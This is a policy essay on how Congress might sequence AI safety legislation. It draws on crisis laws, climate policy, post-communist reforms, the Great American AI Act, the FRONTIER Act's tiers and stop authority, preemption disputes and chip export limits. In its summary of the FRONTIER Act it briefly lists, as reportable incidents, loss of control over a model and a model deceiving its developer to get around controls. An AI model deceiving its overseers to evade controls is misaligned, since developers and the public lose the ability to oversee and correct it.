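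A sunset clause is risky because attention fades, but it doesn't always favour the regulated industry. Congress set several surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then kept renewing the main ones until 2020 because the security agencies wanted to keep them. An AI measure with a sunset clause would be safer if an agency used it every week and would argue for its renewal.

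### Whether crisis laws are written before the crisis

Sherman's *The Pre-Positioning Problem* argues that AI safety advocates should do most of their work before a crisis, because the content of crisis legislation in Congress comes almost entirely from proposals already written and from people legislators already know and trust. Sherman cites the 2008 rescue, CIRCIA and the PATRIOT Act as evidence. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act within weeks of September 11, enacting surveillance proposals that had been waiting for support.

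CIRCIA fits the claim about content fairly well, but the rescue fits it less well than Sherman suggests. Sherman dates the three-page bill to months before the crisis, but Treasury officials drafted it in the days after Lehman failed. In April 2008 they had written a memo of options, known as the "break the glass" plan. Congress rewrote the three-page bill, and within two weeks of its passage the Treasury announced that it would spend $250 billion on shares in banks instead of the mortgage assets it had asked to buy. The memo had included buying shares as an option. The officials' preparation was useful mainly because they had thought through several responses and could switch between them, which a single polished bill would not have helped them do.

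Congress has also passed important crisis laws that nobody had drafted beforehand. Three days after September 11, it authorised force against those responsible, in a text that the White House and congressional leaders wrote after the attacks. Presidents of both parties relied on that text for the next two decades, including against groups that did not exist in 2001. In March 2020, about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program, which offered forgivable loans to small businesses. The programme was new, but it ran through an existing federal loan scheme and its participating banks. An institution that can act may therefore matter as much as a bill drafted in advance, which is another reason to build up CAISI before anyone knows what Congress will ask it to do.

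A more serious weakness is that all three of Sherman's examples became law. To learn whether preparation makes a law more likely, we would also have to count the prepared proposals that failed after a crisis. Campaigners had worked for years to extend background checks for gun buyers when a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012. Four months later, a bipartisan proposal got 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Members of Congress had been introducing bills on data breaches for more than a decade when the credit reporting company Equifax lost the personal data of about 147 million people in 2017. None of those bills passed, though Congress did give consumers free credit freezes in the 2018 law that loosened Dodd-Frank.

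Preparation therefore seems to affect what a crisis law contains more than whether one passes. Outsiders may also gain less from preparing than Sherman hopes. Sherman concedes that the proposals behind all three laws came through relationships inside government. Warren's bureau is an encouraging exception, though she too held an official post by the time Congress created it.

The AI companies have prepared as well. Sherman counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists, and OpenAI and Anthropic published their own frameworks for federal law in 2026. Legislators who need a finished text quickly may well pick one of these.

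Advocates who plan to start with light measures have good reason to draft the heavy ones now. A serious incident could briefly make an emergency shutdown power possible years ahead of their schedule. A draft that specialists had already criticised and corrected would be much safer than one written in three days, especially if the law lasted for twenty years.

### Climate policy and the order that leads to a carbon price

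Climate researchers have made the most detailed case for sequencing. Few countries began with a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for each ton they emit through a tax or a market in permits, though most economists think it is the cheapest way to cut emissions. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (2017), point out that most support for clean technology came before any direct carbon price. They argue that in California and the European Union this support created industries with an interest in further cuts and made the necessary technology cheaper. They also warn that companies can capture too much of the money and that a country can get stuck with an inefficient policy.

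In *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017), Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues turned this into a method for choosing the first step. They published it as a journal article, *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, in 2018. Their method is for a government to ask what prevents it from adopting the strong measure and begin with something that removes the obstacle. Legal Planet's *What stands in the way becomes the way* (2018) describes this as letting the barriers to future policy guide present policy. Pahle and colleagues did not discuss AI, but each of the four kinds of barrier they named has a rough counterpart there.

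| Barrier to a strong measure | Response in climate policy | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| High cost | Subsidies that made solar and wind power cheaper | Public money for test methods that every developer can use |
| Organised opponents and no organised supporters | A renewables industry that wants stricter targets; exemptions for heavy industry | Auditors, security firms and businesses that want safer models |
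| Weak institutions | Building up regulators before giving them harder tasks | Expert staff and secure facilities at CAISI |
| Businesses moving to places with weaker rules | Wider coverage and free permits for exposed industries | Agreements with other countries; a registry of AI chips |

In 2000, Germany guaranteed producers of renewable power a fixed price for many years, at a time when solar power needed support of about €500 per megawatt-hour. As producers built more, costs fell close to those of fossil fuels, although by the end the world market was driving most of the reduction. The government raised its target for renewable electricity from 20% by 2020 to 30%, and later to at least 80% by 2050.

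The German scheme's success nearly ended it by raising costs for consumers, who paid for the guaranteed prices through a surcharge on their bills. In a single year, the surcharge rose from €35.90 to €52.70 per megawatt-hour. The government responded by moving to auctions. It also exempted more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity, from some or all of the surcharge. Pahle and colleagues think these changes allowed the scheme to survive. The exemptions were a concession to the industries best able to block it. They resemble the bargains in Martinelli and Tommasi's model, but Germany made them after the first step instead of including them in the original package.

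California started with air pollution and energy conservation. It regulated emissions from new cars in 2002 and passed a much broader climate law in 2006, which led to a market in permits. By 2010, when opponents tried to suspend that law by popular vote, the state had enough green businesses to help defeat them. Pahle and colleagues say that to establish that one policy led to another, a researcher must identify a barrier, explain how the earlier policy removed it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. They describe this as very difficult in practice, and they think California's permit market came from official advice to cover more sectors rather than from an earlier policy removing a barrier.

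In *Starting low, reaching high?*, Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle later examined the EU's emissions market and renewables laws and found that sequencing also works within a single policy, helped by tools to control costs, compensation for reluctant parties and opportunities to learn. The emissions market first gave power companies free permits and later made them buy permits at auction. An AI law could similarly require developers to let CAISI test their models but make the results advisory at first. That would help only if the original statute specified when the results would become binding, because otherwise supporters would have to win another vote in Congress.

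### Testing the climate argument across countries

Germany and California are leaders in climate policy, so they may not be typical. In *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) looked for the same order in the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. They sorted national climate policies into eight types, including regulation, subsidies, research, voluntary agreements and carbon pricing. For the 15 countries that had adopted a national carbon price by the end of 2020, they recorded when each type first appeared in each of six sectors and worked out which types tended to precede others.

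Carbon pricing came last in 12 of the 15 countries. Regulation, subsidies, information and general policy support usually came early. The average gap between the earlier policies and the carbon price was about 5 years in the EU countries, 10 in Switzerland, 13 in Japan and 18 in Canada.

Linsenmeier and colleagues also scored each country from 0 to 48 by how many combinations of policy type and sector it had already used. Countries that adopted a carbon price in a given year scored about 11 points higher on average than countries that had not adopted one. Adopters with higher scores also tended to start with a higher price, though this result depended more on which countries were in the sample.

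The regular order has at least three possible explanations. The early policies may have removed barriers to the carbon price. Governments that already planned a carbon price may have adopted the other policies to prepare for it. Or some countries may have cared more about the climate and so done more of everything. Linsenmeier and colleagues acknowledge all three and do not claim to have shown cause. The link between earlier policies and a carbon price weakened when they allowed for differences between countries, such as income and fossil fuel reserves, so those differences probably explain part of it. Even if the earlier policies had no effect, the least popular measure would tend to come last.

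The sample also contains only about 11 separate cases, because five of the 15 countries were EU members that adopted carbon pricing through a single EU decision in 2003. It leaves out pioneers such as Sweden and Norway because the data on their other policies was incomplete. And the ranking includes only countries that reached a carbon price. About 150 countries still had none at the end of 2020. Some were large emitters where years of lighter measures had not yet led to a carbon price, even though they had already used as many kinds of climate policy as other countries had when they adopted one.

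Later events have made the climate record less encouraging. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014. Canada, which took the longest to introduce one, ended its carbon charge on consumers in 2025. The United States offered large subsidies for clean energy in 2022, and much of the investment went to Republican districts. In 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal the tax credits hastily. Congress cut back many of them anyway in July 2025, and nearly all of the 18 still in office voted for the bill. The supporters a first step creates may need much longer than three years to become strong enough to defend it, and even then they may lose to party loyalty. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* had already noted another limit of starting with subsidies, that their cost grows with the industry that benefits.

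Governments that adopted a carbon price more recently did so with fewer earlier policies in place. Linsenmeier and colleagues suggest this is because clean technology had become cheaper and governments learn from one another. A late starter may not need to repeat every step. This gives some support for copying a working AI law from California or the EU, and it weakens the idea that each country has to begin with the mildest measure.

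### Reversals in the former communist economies

Dewatripont and Roland's model centres on the risk that a country will have to undo its reforms. Merlevede and Schoors (2005), in *On the speed of economic reform*, measured this risk in 25 countries that left communism between 1990 and 1992. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development had scored each country's reforms from 1 (a planned economy) to 4.3 (a market economy). Merlevede and Schoors counted any fall in a country's average score as a reversal, and 12 of the 25 countries had at least one.

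They first estimated how reform, growth and foreign investment affected one another. A one-point rise in the reform score reduced growth by about 12 percentage points in the same year, though this estimate is imprecise. It then added about 3 points in each later year. Undoing reforms also reduced growth, and by more in countries that had reformed further.

A simulation based on these estimates compared rapid reform, completed in four years, with gradual reform, completed in nine, in an average country. If the reforms were not reversed, rapid reform caused a deeper slump but produced higher output from about the fifth year. If reforms on both paths fell back to a score of 2 in the third year, the reversal was much larger for the rapid reformer, and its output was still lower at the end of the simulation.

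The better path therefore depends on how likely a reversal is. The table shows the lowest probability of reversal at which gradual reform is better. Each range covers reversals in the third, fourth or fifth year.

| What the decision-maker cares about | Probability of reversal at which gradual reform is better |
|---|---|
| Output at the end of the transition | 41–52% |
| Total output over the whole transition | 26–31% |
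| The same, with later years counting for less | 22–28% |
| Output at an election four years after reform begins | 8–12% |
| Total output up to an election after six years | 2–4% |

For a government that cares about total output, a threshold of 29% means that rapid reform's loss relative to gradual reform after a reversal is about two and a half times its gain without one. Almost half of the countries reversed some reforms, so caution looks sensible. Politicians who face an early election have even more reason for caution, because the slump comes before the benefits. The one exception Merlevede and Schoors found is when voters only ask whether the economy has started growing again. Rapid reform is then the better gamble, because growth returns by the fourth year, a year or two sooner than under gradual reform.

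These results depend on the simulation's assumption that rapid and gradual reforms are equally likely to be reversed. Advocates of rapid reform would reject that assumption because they expect speed itself to make reversal less likely. The gradual reformer in the simulation also always finishes. If the reformer could lose the necessary votes halfway through, as could happen in Congress on AI, the threshold for preferring gradual reform would be higher.

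Reversing some AI measures would also do less damage than reversing an economic reform. A country that privatises its industries and then changes course disrupts its whole economy. If Congress required audits of five AI developers and then repealed the requirement, the audit firms would lose business and the developers would have wasted some money, but few other people would notice. The greater harm would be political, because opponents could point to the failed law whenever anyone proposed another. If officials had used a new power to halt a widely used model, repealing that power would be more like reversing an economic reform, because many businesses would already have lost money from the halt. The risk of reversal is therefore a reason for caution about measures that impose large costs at once, but a weak reason to delay measures that can be undone with little harm.

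### How far these comparisons apply to AI

The sample of former communist countries includes some that went backwards, which gives it one advantage over the other three comparisons. People study the Solarium Commission because much of its advice became law, and they study California and Germany because their climate policies grew stronger. A commission whose report nobody used, or a subsidy that led only to more subsidies, is less likely to appear in an article on sequencing. The evidence therefore overstates how often a first step leads to a second, though nobody knows by how much.

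The same conditions can also cause both steps, even if the first has no effect on the second. Dodd-Frank followed the rescue partly because the crisis behind it had not ended. If Congress passed an AI reporting law in 2027 and a shutdown power in 2028, the reports might have persuaded Congress to add the power, but a run of serious incidents could also have led to both laws. One sign that the reports had mattered would be legislators relying on facts available only from them.

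The most obvious difference is that AI changes faster. A coal plant in 2015 warmed the planet in much the same way as one in 1995, so a climate policy that took 15 years to prepare still addressed the right problem. A test that CAISI designs in 2027 may be useless for the models of 2029. If Leicht is right that the next window will last less than a year, Congress also can't wait, as Germany did, for a first measure to build an industry of supporters. The first measure would have to help the second mostly through its design, for example by setting a date on which advisory tests become binding.

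Evidence should come faster for AI, within months of a new model or incident, whereas the former communist countries waited years to find out whether their reforms had worked.

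## Reform packages and ordinary bills in Congress

CIRCIA, the cyber incident reporting law, reached the president in March 2022 as a small part of a spending bill of more than 2,700 pages. Three months earlier, negotiators had left a similar text out of the annual defence bill, so its supporters had to wait for another large bill. Many federal measures now pass as parts of larger bills, so a legislator who has decided which AI measure to adopt first also has to decide which bill to put it in.

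The House Speaker sends an ordinary bill to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. The committee can hold hearings, amend the text and send it to the full chamber, but most bills go no further than the referral. A package covers several subjects in one vote, so groups can trade support, but more committees can claim jurisdiction over it. Leaders can avoid much of the committee process by attaching the text to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as an annual spending bill or the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy.

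### Why one vote makes trades possible

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic explanation of vote trading in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A majority vote counts how many people are for or against a measure, but not how much they care, so people who care a lot about one measure have reason to offer their votes on another in exchange for support.

Suppose a legislature has three blocs of equal size. Bloc A has a measure that benefits it by 5 and harms each of the other blocs by 2. Bloc B has a measure that benefits B and harms the others by the same amounts. Each measure fails alone, by two blocs to one. If A and B combine the measures in one bill, each gains 3, so both vote for the bill and it passes. Bloc C loses 4, but the three blocs together gain 2.

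The political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams showed in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973) that trades can also leave everyone worse off. If each measure is worth only 3 to its sponsor, A and B still gain 1 each by combining theirs. But C can make similar trades for a measure of its own. Once all three measures have passed, each bloc has gained 3 from its own and lost 4 from the other two, because the traders ignored the harm to whoever was outside each deal. A bargain between AI developers and safety groups could similarly harm people who rely on state laws that neither side cares much about.

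A single vote also solves the problem that Martinelli and Tommasi identified, because neither side can take its half of a bargain and then block the other half. Since 1973, American farm bills have combined crop subsidies for rural members with food stamps for urban ones. In June 2013 the House rejected the combined bill. Republican leaders split it and passed each half by fewer than ten votes, with no Democratic support. Negotiators then had to recombine the halves to get a law in February 2014.

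The opposite happened in 1850, when Senator Henry Clay combined several measures on slavery and the western territories into one bill. He hoped each side would accept what it disliked to get what it wanted, but opponents of the different parts joined to defeat the bill. Stephen Douglas got the parts passed separately within weeks, because a group of moderates could vote with the North on some and with the South on others. A package helps if members want their own part more than they dislike the rest, but otherwise it unites the opponents of each part.

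The political scientist Glen Krutz writes in *Hitching a Ride* (2001) that modern omnibus bills, which cover many unrelated subjects, usually have a core with wide support that gets the other items passed. In *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson traced bills that became law as provisions of other bills. They found that more Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own.

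Attaching a controversial AI measure to a large bill would not necessarily get it passed. Leaders choose what to attach, and they have little reason to accept anything that endangers the rest of the bill. The measures that pass this way therefore tend to be less controversial, and their record overstates the chances of a controversial one. Many have already been through a committee, so ordinary committee work is often the first step toward inclusion in a package.

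Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which set up federal coordination of AI research, as part of that year's defence bill. President Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him, the only time it did so in his first term. An AI measure attached to a bill that members badly want can therefore survive a veto that would kill it as a standalone bill. However, the Act gave companies no new safety duties, so nobody had much reason to oppose it.

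### Splitting the Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act was an attempt at a broad package. Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that AI policy would last only "if it's written by both parties".

The draft combined safety duties for frontier developers with a three-year freeze on state laws on how companies develop AI models. It also included provisions for members with little interest in either. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) lists funding for CAISI, whistleblower protections, tougher penalties for fraud committed with AI, research on jobs, and university scholarships. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year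 preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would also have extended a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. That law's long-term renewal was stalled in Congress.

The draft was so broad that, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any of them could have asked for changes or been slow. Obernolte and Trahan therefore split it into 11 bills so that each committee would get the part it was responsible for. Obernolte said in September that the House could recombine the bills for a floor vote in December.

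The number of pieces that have cleared a committee is less clear, but it is probably below eleven. Saxena first reports that the House Science Committee approved eleven bills in July, but later says that the eleven went to different committees and that Science approved only those assigned to it. The second account seems more likely because it fits the reason for splitting the draft. None of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

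The frontier safety rules, the part of the package that matters most here, became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which was not among the bills that cleared committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July, with no further action by early September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, but by the end of that month news reports described a rewrite. A December vote on the recombined package now looks very unlikely. Any of the bills not enacted by the time this Congress ends in early January will die, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

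Splitting the draft made the committees' work easier but weakened the bargain. The FRONTIER Act keeps the safety duties and preemption together. Its official summary does not mention the whistleblower protections or the money for CAISI, so a member who accepted preemption to get those would have to trust that they would pass separately. Leaders could solve this by recombining all the pieces in one bill.

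### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the July bill. Four of the six sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). The bill places more duties on larger developers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the thresholds for the tiers.

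| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an independent auditor every year |
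| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Keep a licensed outside organisation to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it has happened, compared with 15 days in California. If people were in imminent danger, developers would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Reportable incidents include theft of a model, loss of control over it, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Congress would write these definitions into the statute, which should avoid the long argument that has delayed CIRCIA. Because the duty also covers unreleased models, it would probably have applied to the Hugging Face breach in July.

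The licensed verifier that a very large developer must hire has a harder job than the annual auditor, because it also judges whether the developer's framework is good enough. The standard is that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk, but there is no agreed way to measure this yet. Verifiers would report at least every six months to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could revoke their licences.

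If the bill became law on 1 April 2027, the system for receiving incident reports would be due by late September. Frameworks, audits and registration would follow in April 2028. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the Under Secretary licensing the first one able to take on the work. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days, that deadline would fall in late September 2028 at the earliest.

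The bill also contains a form of stop authority, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Before making a finding, the Secretary would have to apply any relevant test methods the department had published, but could still act if CAISI had not finished developing such methods.

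This section would also benefit developers, because it would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could challenge an order at a hearing and in court. These protections matter more than they would have a year ago. In June the administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a set of conditions for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). A company that already faces informal pressure to stop may prefer a law that limits that pressure.

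### Preemption as the price of a deal

The largest concession to developers is preemption. Since 2025, Republicans and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have proposed several versions, each of which would require safety advocates to give up something different.

| Date | Proposal | State laws affected | Federal safety duties in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Budget reconciliation bill | State AI laws, for 10 years | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
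| Late 2025 | Annual defence bill | Enforcement of state AI laws | No agreed federal standard | Republicans dropped it |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Laws on developing AI models, for 3 years | Frameworks, audits and incident reports | Sponsors split it up |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers' duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | The tiers above, plus emergency orders | No vote |
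| November 2026 | Trahan's revised outline | Only laws that protect people less than the federal one | The July duties, with additions | Full text not out by 29 November |

Preemption of state AI laws failed in 2025 even though the Republican majority had two bills it was determined to pass. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz briefly agreed to shorten the proposed 10-year moratorium to five years and protect state laws on child safety, but Blackburn withdrew from the deal and moved to remove the provision entirely. There was less opposition than the 99 to 1 vote for removal suggests, because Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium voted to remove it once they knew it would fail. Republican lawmakers tried again with the defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but they gave up that attempt too, according to *Republicans drop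 Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

Neither attempt offered opponents a federal law to replace the state laws they would lose. President Trump then used an executive order in December 2025 to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no power to override state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Companies that want lasting preemption therefore still need Congress to pass a law.

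The June draft was the first of these proposals to offer transparency and audit duties in exchange for the freeze. Both would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Some accounts, including *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), give the July bill, the FRONTIER Act, the same time limit. But the bill's official summary lists no expiry date, and its preemption would apparently be permanent. That preemption is also narrower than the June draft's. For example, the June draft would have displaced a California law that makes developers summarise their training data. The July bill would probably leave that law in place, because the law has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

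Critics focused on what states would no longer be able to do later. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would be a "generational mistake" because it turned the minimum that states had set into a maximum. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, which they expected companies to use in court against state laws well outside its intended scope. One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own AI safety bill died after the White House opposed it. He called three years "a lifetime in AI" on a panel in December.

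In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it worse than nothing as written. His objection was to the broader version and would carry less weight against the July text, which is stronger than California's law in several respects. A critic who accepts the July text's duties can still worry that Congress will be slow to update them and states could no longer step in, or that preemption would take effect before the federal replacement did.

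The sponsors replied that developers need one national standard. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office described the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Trahan's office added that state attorneys general would help enforce the federal duties. The July bill lets them receive incident reports and sue, and it leaves in place general consumer law, rules for businesses that use AI, and laws that protect children.

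The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by roughly $600 billion in the years to 2035, nearly all of it extra tax from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the value of preempting a few duties on the largest developers. Companies that must meet three or four similar frontier laws have extra paperwork, but they can often satisfy all of them by following the strictest.

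The disagreement over catastrophic risk is narrower than it sounds in slogans. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and fraud, deepfakes and child safety to the states. Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept narrow preemption once Congress had enacted and implemented a strong framework with government-set standards, tests before release, and a way to stop dangerous models. The July bill meets some of these conditions, but it relies on private verifiers from the start. The group wants the government to do the verification until a market of qualified private firms exists.

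After the election, Trahan revised her proposal so that safety advocates would have to concede less. Her outline of 19 November replaces the July clause with "floor preemption", under which a state law stays in force if it is more protective than the federal one. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models.

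It may be unclear which law is more protective. California's reporting deadline is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's, but its whistleblower protection covers something that the summary of the July bill omits. If courts compared whole laws, one strong section might preserve several weak ones. If they compared individual provisions, companies would have to follow a mixture of the two laws. Congress could avoid many years of litigation by specifying which comparison courts should use.

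A floor also gives companies much less in exchange for new duties, because any state could still go further. In the earlier example of Martinelli and Tommasi's model, federal standards made the companies 3 worse off and full preemption made them 5 better off. If floor preemption is worth only 1 to them, the package leaves them 2 worse off, and they have reason to block it. A compromise on preemption that was worth 4 to the companies and made safety advocates only 1 worse off would leave both sides ahead under the whole package. One candidate is full preemption of state frontier safety duties alone, beginning when the federal duties take effect and ending if they lapse.

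The companies' bargaining position has also worsened. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, so developers can expect more state laws. They now have more to gain from a federal bargain, but Congress is less inclined to offer one. Some Republicans, such as Blackburn and Fiefia, also dislike preemption, so a bill that sets only a floor might win the four Republican senators it needs without the companies' support. It would still have to get past a president who has asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

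### How chip limits got into the defence bill

Limits on selling AI chips to China have moved much faster. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to put three bills in the final defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to include them. The final text was not yet public and both chambers still had to pass it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

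The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres outside China. The Match Act would restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track exported chips or monitor the owner's inventory. This is a form of compute registration that applies abroad.

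These bills had several advantages over the FRONTIER Act. They dealt with China and national security, so they suited a defence bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved the Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January (Kasanmascheff 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House version of the defence bill had no comparable provisions, but House and Senate negotiators can add text when they reconcile the two versions. In November, a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese agent increased the pressure for chip limits. House leaders of both parties supported adding them.

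A similar measure failed under the same procedure a year earlier. The Gain AI Act, which would have given US companies priority in buying advanced chips, was being considered for the 2025 defence bill until Nvidia and the White House got it removed. Negotiators work largely in private, so a well-connected opponent has to persuade only a few people. This time, Nvidia had already told investors to expect no revenue from China, and Trump had said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips. The negotiators also softened the measure, so equipment makers would need permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban.

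In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman warns against using the defence bill this way. He voted for the 1998 defence bill, which classified commercial satellites as munitions after reports that American companies might have helped China's rocket programme. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts so they could sell them free of the new rules. He fears that chip limits will help Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

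Huawei's growth could have several causes, including the Chinese government's wish to stop depending on American chips, so the figures are not conclusive. But the satellite case does show that a mistake in a package can last a long time. Congress did not restore the president's power to relax the satellite rules until the defence bill for 2013. Nobody has to defend a minor provision of a defence bill in a separate vote, and changing it later usually means adding the change to another large bill.

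If the chip limits become law, they will be the first major AI restrictions Congress adopts after the events of 2026, although few lists of safety measures put them first. Congress will have adopted them because committees had approved the ideas and a suitable bill was about to pass. The frontier safety rules had a detailed text, but no committee had approved it.

### Which committees would write the law in 2027

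Democrats will choose the committee chairs in January, and they have not agreed on how to organise work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Incoming chairs have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, John Hickenlooper wants a select committee to coordinate work now spread over several committees. Chris Van Hollen proposed a joint committee of both chambers that would leave nearly finished bills with existing committees. He then lost the contest for Senate leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

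A new committee could help or hinder, depending on its powers. In 2007 the House created a select committee on climate change that could hold hearings but not write bills. The Energy and Commerce Committee wrote the climate bill that passed the House in 2009 and died in the Senate. In 2002 House leaders gave a temporary committee of nine members the power to combine proposals from about a dozen standing committees into one bill to create the Department of Homeland Security. The House passed that bill about a month after it was introduced. A committee with that power could reassemble the Great American AI Act. One that could only investigate might give members a better understanding of AI, as Marsh hopes, but it would leave the eight claims on the bill unchanged.

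Leaders can also push a bill through the existing committees. The Speaker may set a deadline for any committee with a secondary claim on a bill, and the FRONTIER Act's referral to the Science Committee already allows for a deadline. This suggests that the number of committees seriously obstructs a bill mainly when leaders do not want to spend time on it.

Some measures need less from the committees than others. CAISI already exists, so Congress can give it more money in an annual spending bill. The measure that takes longest to build may therefore have the easiest route through Congress, though its funding would be at risk every year. A budget reconciliation bill could also fund CAISI and would need only a simple majority in the Senate. But Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so a reconciliation bill could not include a duty to report incidents.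 Sponsors of the 2025 moratorium had tried to satisfy those rules by tying it to broadband money.

Incident reporting, audits and an emergency power over dangerous models would need either their own bill, with 60 votes in the Senate, or a place in a bill such as the next defence bill. The armed services committees usually write the defence bill in late spring or early summer, and Congress usually passes it in December. On Leicht's timetable, the final vote would come just as the window closed. Supporters would need the relevant committees to approve an AI text by about the summer of 2027, before negotiators start deciding what to include.

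## How AI laws have followed one another since 2023

Governments have already tried several of the sequences open to Congress. President Biden began with a reporting requirement, California with a strong bill that failed, the European Union with one broad act, China with a filing system and Britain with a testing institute. These cases are too few and too different to isolate the effect of sequence, but their dates and drafts show which first measures lasted and whether the second measures drew on the first.

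### The executive order of 2023

President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those companies had to say how they protected the model from theft and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of those clusters. Because the order relied on the Defense Production Act, Biden didn't need a vote in Congress. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

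Trump lost almost nothing by revoking the reporting duty, because the reports were confidential, so nobody outside government relied on them, and companies had spent little on producing them. A rule like this is more likely to disappear before officials have made much use of it than to become a statute that is hard to repeal.

The testing office lasted longer. The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute within days of the order, and the Trump administration kept it, renaming it CAISI and giving it more national security work. An office with technical staff and access to unreleased models was useful even to an administration with little interest in regulating AI.

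The order's threshold also remained in use after the order ended. California legislators used the same figure when they wrote SB 1047 in early 2024, and it is still in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. The order therefore helped later laws by giving drafters a definition, but there is no sign that it created support for those laws.

### California after the veto of SB 1047

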